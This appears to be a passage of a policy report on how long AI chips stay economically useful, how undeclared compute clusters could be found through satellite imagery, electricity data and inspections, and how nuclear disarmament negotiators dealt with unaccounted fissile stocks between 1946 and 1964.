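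These numbers are accounting estimates and don't measure how often chips fail. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in Amazon's 2025 annual report list the useful lives of equipment among the company's estimates and warn that actual results could differ materially. Amazon's filings, collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, attribute the 2025 reduction to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI, and don't mention breakdowns. When Amazon lengthened the schedule in 2022, its finance chief told investors about more efficient software. The schedules also cover ordinary servers, and the big cloud companies had adopted six-year schedules before they did most of their spending on AI chips. A server can keep running after its book value reaches zero, or be scrapped well before then.

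### Burry, Princeton and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 American housing collapse, thinks the depreciation schedules are much too long. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry estimates that they will understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argues that Nvidia's new products, released every 12 to 18 months, each shorten the economic life of earlier chips.

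This argument is usually associated with a chip life of two to three years, but Burry's total doesn't seem to require one that short. Shaping Tomorrow cites a separate calculation in which a four-year life would add about $200 billion of depreciation over three years. Duprey also points out that Burry's complaint is about reported earnings and is compatible with old chips keeping some commercial value.

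Nvidia has answered such criticism by pointing to the second-hand market, where buyers put older chips to other uses. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* that this defence works only if there are enough buyers for the old chips and new chips arrive slowly enough for those buyers to absorb the old ones. He doubts that either condition holds. Nvidia's sales have grown far faster than the number of potential second-hand buyers, and anyone buying a used H100 also needs a data centre to put it in, but the companies that have data centres are mostly the ones trying to sell.

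Kshirsagar's third point is about rents, because renting a chip is a substitute for buying a used one. H100 rents had fallen about 70 per cent from a peak of more than $8 an hour. On 17 December 2025 they were $2.10 an hour, and A100 rents were $1.35. He concluded that both had fallen to operating costs plus a small margin, and that once Blackwell chips became plentiful, H100s in data centres short of power would be uneconomic at any rent.

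The claim about operating costs looks wrong. On the assumptions in the example above, running an H100 costs 65 cents an hour, less than a third of $2.10. Operating costs near $2 would require spending more than ten times as much on space and upkeep as on electricity. The rents may well have been too low to repay what owners had spent on the chips, which matters to investors, but an owner who has already bought a chip still makes money by renting it out for more than it costs to run. The small gap between the two rents, which Kshirsagar treats as a sign of collapse, could equally show that the A100 had kept its rental value well, since a chip from 2020 was earning 64 per cent as much as its successor.

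Defenders of long depreciation schedules describe a "value cascade", in which a chip moves to less demanding work as it ages. In SiliconANGLE's version, a chip trains leading models for two years, answers users' requests for the next two, and then does less urgent work, such as processing documents overnight. SiliconANGLE still expects the big cloud companies to settle on five-year schedules rather than six-year ones. It discloses that many of the companies it discusses sponsor its affiliated video service.

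Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, gives three more reasons why old chips could stay useful, in a note described in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). Better software can make an A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch. A larger number of old chips can often replace a smaller number of new ones for running finished models. China wants more chips than it can get, so the black market would take many that American owners no longer needed. If the last point is right, some chips that disappear from American data centres will return to service abroad.

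### Rents for A100s and H100s through late 2026

Rents are better evidence than depreciation schedules because people actually pay them, but the available indexes measure different things. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts, while other indexes track hourly rentals or advertised prices. The table gives H100 rents from several indexes, so differences between rows may partly reflect what each index measures.

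| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | Rental index | CITP Blog |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Hourly cloud rental | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rental | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed transactions | EconoTimes |
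| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised | EconoTimes |

The last two rows cover almost the same week but differ by 29 per cent, so small movements mean little. The overall rise is harder to dismiss, because SemiAnalysis' contract index climbed almost 40 per cent in five months while Blackwell chips were spreading and most observers had expected H100 rents to fall.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May 2026 that A100 rents had also risen, by 15 per cent since the start of the year, compared with 20 per cent for H100s, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in reporting strong demand, but Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data publishes rental indexes, also reported in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents for both chips had risen 15 to 20 per cent. A 15 per cent rise on December's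 $1.35 would put an A100 at about $1.55 an hour, roughly six years after its launch.

Chips from before 2020 have held their value less well. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median advertised rent for three age groups. Between October 2024 and November 2026, rent for the group with the A100 and H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while rent for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, but a 40 per cent fall during a shortage suggests that chips do eventually lose rental value as they age. Old chips are still worth something, however. *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that V100s, now approaching ten years old, have a new use running medium-sized language models. Versions with more memory sell for about $200 extra second-hand.

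The market turned in late November 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, cites The Information's finding that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Burry responded that the decline was only beginning. Hourly rents for B200s fell less, by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November, and Elon Musk said that prices for large training clusters were still rising.

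These figures are for new chips, but cheaper new chips will presumably make old ones cheaper too. If H100 rents also fell by 40 per cent from October's $2.74, they would be $1.64, still two and a half times the assumed running cost. Rents could fall further. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that for most of 2026 AI companies paid more for chips while charging their own customers less, which they cannot do indefinitely.

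So far, though, rents are evidence against a life of two or three years. The oldest H100s are about four years old and A100s are older still, and both earn well above what they cost to run. Kshirsagar's prediction about H100s has also failed, since Blackwell chips became common and H100 rents went up. Burry's accounting complaint is harder to settle. H100 rents fell by two thirds, from $8 at the peak to $2.74 in October 2026, which is faster than a six-year schedule would write off the chip's cost. However, the peak came during an earlier shortage, so measuring from it tends to overstate the decline, and no H100 has yet reached its sixth year.

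### Economic life under a production cap

The effect of a limit on chips depends on whether owners keep their old ones running, and a production cap would change that decision. Owners retire working chips mostly to make room for better ones. If chipmakers stopped producing altogether, there would soon be no better chips to install, so owners would have reason to keep any chip that earned more than its running cost. H100s currently earn about four times theirs. Lifetimes observed while the market is growing therefore probably understate lifetimes after a halt.

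During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, with some renewals running through 2028. AI developers kept their H100 clusters even while installing much newer ones. SemiAnalysis concludes that higher rents extend the economic life of existing chips. It has a commercial interest in this market, because it helps arrange rentals and sells market data, but its staff would see such renewals at first hand. The rise in H100 rents that 정 reports for August and September had a similar cause, because companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips rented H100s instead.

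Amazon's accounts support the same conclusion over a longer period. SiliconANGLE links the 2020 extension partly to the slowing of Moore's law, the long trend of chips fitting more transistors every couple of years. Amazon planned to keep its servers longer when hardware progress slowed, then shortened the schedule for some of them when AI sped progress up again. A halt would be a much more extreme slowdown than any in that period.

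Nobody has observed a halt in chip production, and 2026 is an imperfect comparison. Chips were scarce that year because demand outran record production. An agreement that stopped production might also restrict what chips could compute, and demand could then fall along with supply. The November surplus shows how restrictions on who may use chips can lower rents, even while limits on production raise them. According to 财联社, the new American export rule helped cause the surplus by leaving more chips for sale in the United States. Still, rents would have to fall by about three quarters from October's level before owners had reason to switch off their H100s.

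The economic life of old chips also depends on the design of the limit. A cap on the number of new chips would let designers keep improving them, so owners would still replace some old chips with better ones. A limit on total holdings could shorten economic life. An owner at the limit would have to scrap old chips before installing new ones, and would want to if the new ones used less power or had more memory for the same permitted speed.

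A complete halt would also make repairs more worthwhile. At a profit of $2.09 an hour, a $5,000 repair to an H100 pays for itself in about 100 days, or sooner if rents rise. Companies including Li's already trade refurbished chips. Economic life can't exceed physical life, but a halt would probably narrow the gap between them. The stock would then shrink at roughly the rate of permanent failures, perhaps a few per cent a year, instead of disappearing after the four to six years over which companies depreciate their chips.

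Rental prices matter least for hidden chips, because a government that keeps a secret cluster for military or strategic reasons doesn't need it to make money. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 50,000 H100s would cost about $71 million a year, which a large state could afford for as long as the chips worked.

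## Studies of how well undeclared chips can be found

A secret cluster can run for years, but its chips draw electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, and inspectors can look for both. Two studies from 2026 estimate the smallest group of chips that these signs can help inspectors find. Koopmanschap and Barten focus on satellite images, and Parshall focuses on electricity records.

### Satellite images

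Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if their owners don't try to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A site this large draws about 10 megawatts, and the equipment that removes the heat is conspicuous. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers beside a building that small stands out because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

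Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The last column of the comparison table uses estimates from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who think they probably missed many data centres, including some in China.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
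| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners, as on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to find data centres in satellite images, and it found every one in the sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show that the program can't find small sites, since a program that found half of all such sites would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

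Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the total sample size or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If a program searched all 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have 59,000 addresses to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, however, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published.

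The computing power that 10 megawatts can support depends on the type of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten allow one kilowatt for each H100, which gives 10,000 H100s. Parshall's figure of 1.6 kilowatts, which includes cooling, gives about 6,000. For Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell chips, Parshall's figures give nearly 11,000 H100-equivalents. If satellites keep missing sites below 10 megawatts, they will miss more computing power as chips become more efficient.

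Whether satellites are good enough depends on the rule that inspectors have to enforce. Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey ban training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A single site would need about 117,000 H100s to finish such a run in 100 days, or about 16,000 to finish it in two years, and satellites should be able to find a site of either size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which 117 H100s could reach in 100 days, and satellites are little help in finding a site that small.

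An image of a site can't show how many chips are inside. Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. It based this on gas turbines that looked connected and on earlier posts by Elon Musk, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Inspectors would have no such posts about an undeclared site.

Undeclared chips are harder to find when someone deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They warn that this estimate is very uncertain.

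### The bound of a million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten also use sales records to set a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. They start with the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's data do not trace to a named company, and reason that investigators could probably trace many of these, which leaves "on the order of a million".

The 4.5 million figure comes from data, but the reduction to one million is a judgement. Someone less confident about tracing could just as reasonably choose two or three million. Tracing also shows who owns the chips but not where they are. Megaspeed was a known buyer, yet Nvidia reportedly could not find about 50,000 of the chips it bought. Companies and governments that appear in the records can hide chips too, so more chips could be hidden than the number without a known owner. The data also describe the end of 2025, and the world's stock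 has roughly doubled since.

However, a million chips is far too high as a limit on the size of a single cluster. A million H100s in one place would draw at least a gigawatt, a hundred times the power draw at which satellites can reliably detect a cluster. The figure makes more sense as a guess at the total number of chips the records would leave unexplained, which could be spread across many places.

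The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is more optimistic. It estimates that under Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China, the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The argument is that most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead to the rest. The missing 1.5 per cent would be 300,000 H100-equivalents in a stock of 20 million, or 600,000 in a stock of 40 million.

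Governments could demand records that outside researchers never see, so they should do much better than Epoch AI, which has located about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The precision of the 98.5 per cent figure is harder to believe. The same team writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

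### Electricity records

Parshall studied much smaller sites, starting with 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. With servers and cooling, they continuously draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. That would stand out on a household meter, so the search narrows to businesses. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States, 16 per cent of the total, use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

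The daily pattern of electricity use narrows the search. A building's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that trains AI around the clock comes close to 1. Parshall looked for buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts and have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a sample of real meter readings, 6 out of 796 buildings met this test. In a model of the whole American building stock, about 8 out of 492,000 did. If the share in the real sample held for all 492,000, there would be about 3,700 such buildings, and inspectors could still visit them all. But 16 H100s on their own meter would average 26 kilowatts, below the 50-kilowatt cut-off, so these counts apply to sites with about 30 chips or more.

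Electricity companies already look for smaller loads than this. Sacramento's electricity company helped police search for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what 16 H100s draw. In British Columbia, where growers were stealing electricity, BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount on customers' bills. Theft fell by more than 80 per cent, although Parshall notes that the comparison started late and that smart meters account for much of the early improvement.

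A small site is harder to detect from further up the electricity network. Parshall added the load of 16 H100s to recordings from the California Institute of Technology's campus and tested whether a program could detect when the chips switched on. At the main meter of one building, it detected at least 98 per cent of cases. At a supply line about 20 times larger, detection from readings of the total load was no better than chance. False alarms are another obstacle. A related test set a target of one false alarm a day on each line. The United States has about 200,000 such lines, so a national system would produce about six million false alarms a month at that rate.

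### Random inspections

Meter readings cannot be used to detect a small load within a much larger customer's electricity use. Parshall assumes that inspectors can use them to find any AI site that accounts for at least a fifth of a customer's total. At about 235,000 American sites, 16 H100s would fall below that share, and inspectors would have to visit some of these sites.

Suppose a developer carries out a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over two years, using 131 sites with 16 H100s each. If inspectors visit a randomly chosen share *f* of the candidates, each of the 131 sites escapes with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *f*)<sup>131</sup>. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05:

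(1 − *f*)<sup>131</sup> = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/131</sup> ≈ 0.0226

Inspectors would therefore have to visit 2.26 per cent of the 235,000 candidates. That is about 5,300 visits in two years, or 2,650 a year. By comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The number of visits needed depends heavily on the size of the run, because a smaller run needs fewer sites and a random visit is less likely to hit one. The table gives Parshall's figures for sites of 16 H100s.

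| Training run (FLOP) | Sites needed | Inspections a year if every visit succeeds | Inspections a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

The lower figures assume that inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit the right place. Nobody has measured how often they would, and if they succeeded only half the time, they would need twice as many visits. The calculation also assumes that meter readings catch every site above the one-fifth threshold. The only method Parshall tested, a simple check for lasting rises in monthly use, missed 17 to 26 per cent of these sites. Allowing for those misses multiplies the inspections needed by 1.9. With both corrections, the run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would require about 10,000 inspections a year, still only a third of OSHA's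 total. Parshall discloses that an AI model wrote the appendices containing these corrections, but the sampling formula is standard and reproduces the study's main results.

The study also assumes that inspectors know how large the sites are and that all the sites use grid electricity. If inspectors don't know the size, they need 6,748 inspections a year instead of 2,649 for the run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The study leaves other sources of power for later work.

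Finding one site would expose a violation, but it would not reveal how many chips the violator has. Inspectors who visited 2.26 per cent of the candidates would on average find three of the 131 sites. If they found exactly one, the true number of sites could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 240. Finding none would not rule out hidden sites, because a group of 20 would escape every visit 63 per cent of the time. To find half of the sites by random visits alone, inspectors would have to visit half of the candidates, or more than 117,000 places. The first discovery might be most valuable for its leads, such as serial numbers that can be traced to a seller.

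### Searching at home and checking a rival

Parshall's calculation applies to a government that looks for private violators on its own territory and trusts the electricity data. That government can order utilities to hand over meter readings and chip sellers to hand over customer lists, and it can get warrants to enter business premises. A rival state that suspects the government of hiding chips has none of these powers. Even if an agreement entitled the rival to meter readings, the suspected government would supply both the readings and the list of candidate sites.

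Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites can be used without anyone's permission, whereas aircraft need access to the country's airspace and power monitoring needs help from its utilities. They do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Inspecting on this scale would also be harder for a rival country than for OSHA, a government agency that makes its 30,000 visits a year to workplaces in its own country. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the IAEA's inspections at about 2,900 a year worldwide. A foreign inspectorate would need almost that many in the United States alone to find one of the 131 sites, and few governments have ever accepted anything close to that number.

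Without such access, a rival depends on satellites and spies. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding undeclared chips than published research suggests, and their tips prompted most of the IAEA's investigations of secret nuclear sites, according to Baker. Still, a government with good meter data might find a few dozen chips in its own country, while a rival using satellites could be confident of finding only sites with thousands. An agreement could narrow this gap by allowing challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any suspicious site.

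### Combining records, inspections and witnesses

Baker describes how inspectors could check a country's declared chips with methods from nuclear arms control. To confirm that the declared chips are at a data centre, they would choose serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask the operator to produce those chips. To find undeclared chips there, they would count everything in the server rooms and compare the building with its plans. To find them elsewhere, they would use satellites, purchase records for data-centre equipment, challenge inspections and human sources. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against undeclared chips and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable.

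Fewer of those layers work against chips already missing when the agreement begins. Baker reasons that an undeclared chip must have either been made in secret or left a declared site, and that cameras or inspectors would probably have noticed. This reasoning is sound for chips in the baseline declaration. But a chip that its owner bought in 2025 and left out of the declaration was never at a declared site, so checks on factories, data centres and shipments would come too late. Inspectors would have to find it where it is now or hear about it from someone who knows.

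Inspectors can compare records of chip sales to a company with the chips it has on site. As in Megaspeed's case, this shows how many chips are missing but not where they went. The company's technicians or shipping clerks may know, and a challenge inspection can test what they say. A tip alone is weak evidence, because the accused government can dismiss it as disinformation. It is stronger if the number of chips found at the address in the tip matches the number missing.

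Baker and colleagues add the suppliers of other data-centre equipment, whose documents could point to a site even when the chips' own records no longer lead to it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, also combines several kinds of evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, it includes satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, interviews, protection for whistleblowers, chip tracking and a register of chip locations. Two of the eight proposals in the survey contain no method for finding hidden sites.

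Human sources may be the quickest to put in place, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as highly feasible within a year. They also become more useful as the number of sites grows. Parshall expects 130 sites to need at least one or two full-time technicians, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

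A small site gives off little heat, uses little power and employs few people, so if it escapes one of these methods, it is likely to escape the others as well. Three methods that each missed half of all hidden sites would together miss one in eight if their misses were unrelated, but in practice they would probably miss more.

### Chips in storage

Satellites and meters can only find chips that are running. A chip in a warehouse draws no power and gives off no heat, so a search that located every working cluster in a country could still badly undercount its stock. This would happen even if nobody cheated, because there is a delay between the sale of new chips and their installation.

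Baker's scheme makes states report stored chips and lets inspectors visit declared warehouses. To find undeclared warehouses, inspectors have to rely on purchase records, human sources and challenge inspections. A baseline that covers every existing chip has to start from the number sold, because heat and electricity use reveal only how many are running. Inspectors would then subtract the chips they have seen or can confirm were destroyed, and ask the owners to explain the rest.

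Broken chips would make that difference hard to interpret. At a failure rate of 4 per cent a year, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents loses 800,000 annually, nearly as many as the million in Koopmanschap and Barten's bound. An honest owner who threw away dead chips without keeping records would look the same as one who had hidden working chips in a warehouse. Inspectors could tell them apart by watching owners destroy old chips, which Baker includes in the scheme, but this would not account for chips discarded before the agreement.

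Storage also means that inspectors would have to keep searching for hidden chips after a country joins an agreement. A satellite or meter search on the first day would miss every chip in storage. Those chips would become detectable when someone installed them, perhaps years later, and inspectors would have to correct the baseline whenever they found more.

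## Unaccounted fissile material in the disarmament talks of 1946 to 1964

Governments that tried to limit nuclear weapons also had to worry about stocks that inspectors had never seen, because inspectors could watch a plutonium factory only from the day they arrived. Partly because of this problem, Western governments shifted their main aim during the 1950s from abolishing nuclear weapons to a cutoff, the nuclear counterpart of a production cap on AI chips. The proposed cutoff would ban further production of fissile material for weapons but leave existing stocks in place.

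### The plans of 1946

Some scientists wanted international control before the first bomb existed. According to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged American and Soviet leaders to negotiate during the last two years of the war. The first detailed plan was the American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two men who led the work. Its consultants did not trust inspectors to police nationally run factories, so they proposed an international authority that would itself run the dangerous steps, from mining uranium to making plutonium. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946.

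The committee that sent the report to the Secretary of State called it "a place to begin". The timing was good because there was so little fissile material to account for. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had been making fissile material for about two years. The Soviet Union had not yet made enough for a bomb. An authority that took over the factories then would have inherited short, recent records.

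Washington wanted a working control system before it gave up its bombs, while Moscow wanted the bombs banned first. By 1948 the General Assembly was asking the six leading powers in the talks to find out whether "a basis for agreement" existed, according to a United Nations record of their consultations. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Every further year of production made a baseline harder to establish. A factory loses some material in waste and pipework, and its measurements are never exact, so the unaccounted-for amount tends to grow with output. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, a collection of declassified documents, cites an estimate that American output was enough for about 140 weapons in 1950–51 and for more than 7,000 a year by 1960. An accounting error of 1 per cent would have concealed enough material for one or two weapons in 1950–51 and for 70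 in 1960.

Britain's Ministry of Defence later doubted that any nuclear state could ever account for its past production with absolute accuracy, partly because early records were poor and some had not survived.

### The exchanges of 1955

In early 1955 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were negotiating privately in a UN subcommittee, and their plans were becoming more similar. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) lists several points on which the Western and Soviet proposals of March appeared to agree. One was that existing stocks of nuclear material should go entirely to peaceful uses. Both sides also wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, although the Soviet plan would have done so earlier in the process.

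Either plan would have required inspectors to know how much material each country possessed. That same month, the United States told the subcommittee that this might be impossible. It described difficulties in "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials" and doubted that any plan then in prospect could completely guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons, although it had just co-sponsored a plan to eliminate them. On 19 March President Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen, a former state governor, to review American disarmament policy in light of the new technical problems.

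On 10 May the Soviet Union presented a new plan that adopted Western positions on the size of armed forces and the timing of nuclear disarmament. In a surprising passage on inspection, it argued that states distrusted each other too much to let foreigners inspect industries vital to their security, so an agreement that claimed to authorise such inspection "would create a false sense of security". It also saw "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading inspectors and "organizing the clandestine manufacture of atomic and hydrogen weapons".

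Clemens and Griffiths interpret this as an acknowledgement that states might have hidden nuclear stockpiles, but the words themselves describe only secret manufacture, and the surrounding argument concerns access to industrial plants. The American statement in March, by contrast, was about material that already existed. Inspectors who watched every factory in a country would prevent secret production but could still miss old stocks.

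Secret production and hidden stocks overlap as problems, since a state could secretly make bombs from undeclared plutonium, and any secret factory would eventually create a hidden stock. The Soviet passage of May 1955 therefore concerns hidden stocks by implication, but it directly addresses only secret production and stops short of conceding that nobody could account for past production.

The Soviet plan was also inconsistent, since Moscow proposed to abolish nuclear weapons within about two years while warning that a state could evade the inspectors. It suggested that governments first settle their main Cold War disputes, to increase trust, and that they station observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. The observers might have noticed an army preparing a surprise attack, but they had little chance of finding plutonium in a warehouse. Premier Bulganin defended the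 Soviet position on 11 May by saying, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

Western delegates welcomed the plan, and Jules Moch of France said it looked "too good to be true". A week later, however, their governments adjourned the talks until after a summit in Geneva. When Bulganin presented the plan again at the summit in July, he left out the statement about clandestine weapons. In September Stassen placed a "reservation" on all the disarmament positions the United States had taken before the summit. He and the other Western delegates called for more research into the difficulties of control that Moscow had raised in May.

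Stassen described another gap on 25 January 1956, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States did not have the technical facilities to detect all test explosions. Inspectors would have lost a clue to secret weapons work if a test went undetected. This gap mattered less for a baseline than the gap in the accounts of fissile material, because even perfect detection of tests would not reveal bombs in storage.

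### From abolition to a cutoff

A cutoff avoids much of the accounting problem. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 bombs, and inspectors could overlook 5 per cent of each stock. If both promised to destroy all their bombs and one cheated, the cheater would finish with 50 and the other with none. If they agreed only to stop production, both would keep 1,000 and neither would gain by hiding 50. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no new material went into weapons, but they would not need to know the size of the old stock.

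American policy moved in this direction during 1956. On 1 March Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that the United States would work on arrangements to stop future production of fissile material anywhere in the world from adding to weapons stockpiles. In September he and his advisers discussed Stassen's proposal to put future production under international inspection. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that the military would have to revise all its war plans, but Eisenhower overruled him. Burr's documents show that Eisenhower worried that nuclear weapons would spread to many countries, and that he expected a cutoff to leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability".

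These plans still needed a baseline. In December 1956 Edmund Gullion, a diplomat on the White House disarmament staff, noted that officials had yet to decide whether a cutoff would require states to disclose their past stockpiles or let others verify them. The proposal that the United States took to the United Nations in January 1957 postponed the matter until production was under control. Governments would then reduce their existing stocks and work out how much each had produced in the past, so that they could decide how much material each should transfer to peaceful uses. The records would have been slightly older by then, but the amount of past production to reconstruct would have stopped growing.

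In August 1957 the Western powers offered the cutoff along with a suspension of nuclear tests, reductions in armed forces and other measures, and insisted that Moscow accept the whole package. The Soviet government rejected it and again called for an "absolute prohibition" of nuclear weapons. American officials then began to consider offering the cutoff separately. In February 1960 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that it was "not technically feasible to ban the bomb now" and that the United States had urged a cutoff as a first step.

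### Melman's study of declared inventories

The best public account of why past production was so hard to check came from outside government. Stassen had set up task forces on inspection, but none of their reports had appeared by 1958. That year, a Columbia University group led by Melman produced *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), using only unclassified information. The group was optimistic about inspection in general and thought that monitors could reliably detect nuclear tests and tests of high-altitude missiles, but it was much less hopeful about finding weapons that a state had hidden before the inspectors came.

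Melman considered how inspectors could tell whether a baseline declaration of weapons was complete. Paper records offer some help, because armies give expensive equipment serial numbers and record each transfer. A forger would have to alter many documents consistently, and laboratories can test the age of paper and ink. But a government could keep two sets of books from the start, and Melman did not consider records a firm basis for verification.

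Another method was to estimate a factory's past output from what it had consumed. Inspectors would observe the factory for a while and derive an equation relating its output to inputs such as water or electricity. They would then apply the equation to older records of those inputs and compare the result with the declaration. Two of Melman's contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, tried this at a factory in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. They found that the error could well be larger than an inspector checking a weapons declaration could tolerate, though Melman's summary gives no percentage.

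One cause of error was the factory's rising productivity. Suppose the factory now needs 10 hours of labour per unit and recorded 12,000 hours in an earlier year. The equation would give an output of 1,200 units for that year. If each unit took 12 hours at the time, the factory made only 1,000, and an honest owner who declared 1,000 would seem to be hiding 200.

The method could also miss cheating. If managers had always removed 5 per cent of the output without recording it, an equation based on the factory's records would leave out that 5 per cent too, and its estimates of past output would match the false declaration.

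Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, assuming that about half reached their targets. By the estimate in Burr's collection, the fissile material for 400 warheads was less than 6 per cent of what the United States produced in 1960 alone. A small error in the accounts for several years of production could therefore hide enough material to arm such a force.

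To test the inspection plans, Melman asked three teams of civilians to work out how to evade them. One team concluded that hiding weapons while governments were still introducing disarmament was the method most likely to succeed, and Melman agreed. He wrote that the problem of validating a declared inventory of past production "remains substantially unsolved". He expected that early agreements might control production "but permit and register caches of arms". Such agreements would resemble the American cutoff, except that states would also have to declare the weapons they kept.

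Melman hoped that human sources would make up for some of the weaknesses of physical inspection. An agreement could make reporting violations every citizen's legal duty and protect those who reported them. In a poll for the study in March 1958, 80 per cent of Americans said they would report an attempt to make forbidden weapons in secret. The poll covered six countries, but not the Soviet Union. Its question was about making weapons, and people might be less willing to report an old store that their government considered vital to its defence.

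### Official studies of inspection

American officials studied how accurately inspectors could monitor production after a cutoff. Burr describes a January 1960 report by a committee under Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer. The report relied mainly on material balance accounting, in which inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it and what remains inside. The committee thought a state could probably divert less than 1 per cent of a year's production without detection, and that larger diversions would become increasingly difficult. Inspectors would need a staff of nearly 370 to have reasonable grounds for suspecting a diversion of half a per cent at the uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The report cited another study's estimate that a worldwide system would need 13,000 people by 1968.

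A panel under James Perkins, the president of Cornell University, considered the Soviet Union as a whole in 1961. It concluded that 350 inspectors would have a high probability of detecting whether 2 per cent or more of the 1963 Soviet stockpile had been diverted in a single year. This would leave room for considerable cheating over several years. A state that diverted 1.9 per cent a year for five years without detection would have added 9.5 per cent to its 1963 stock.

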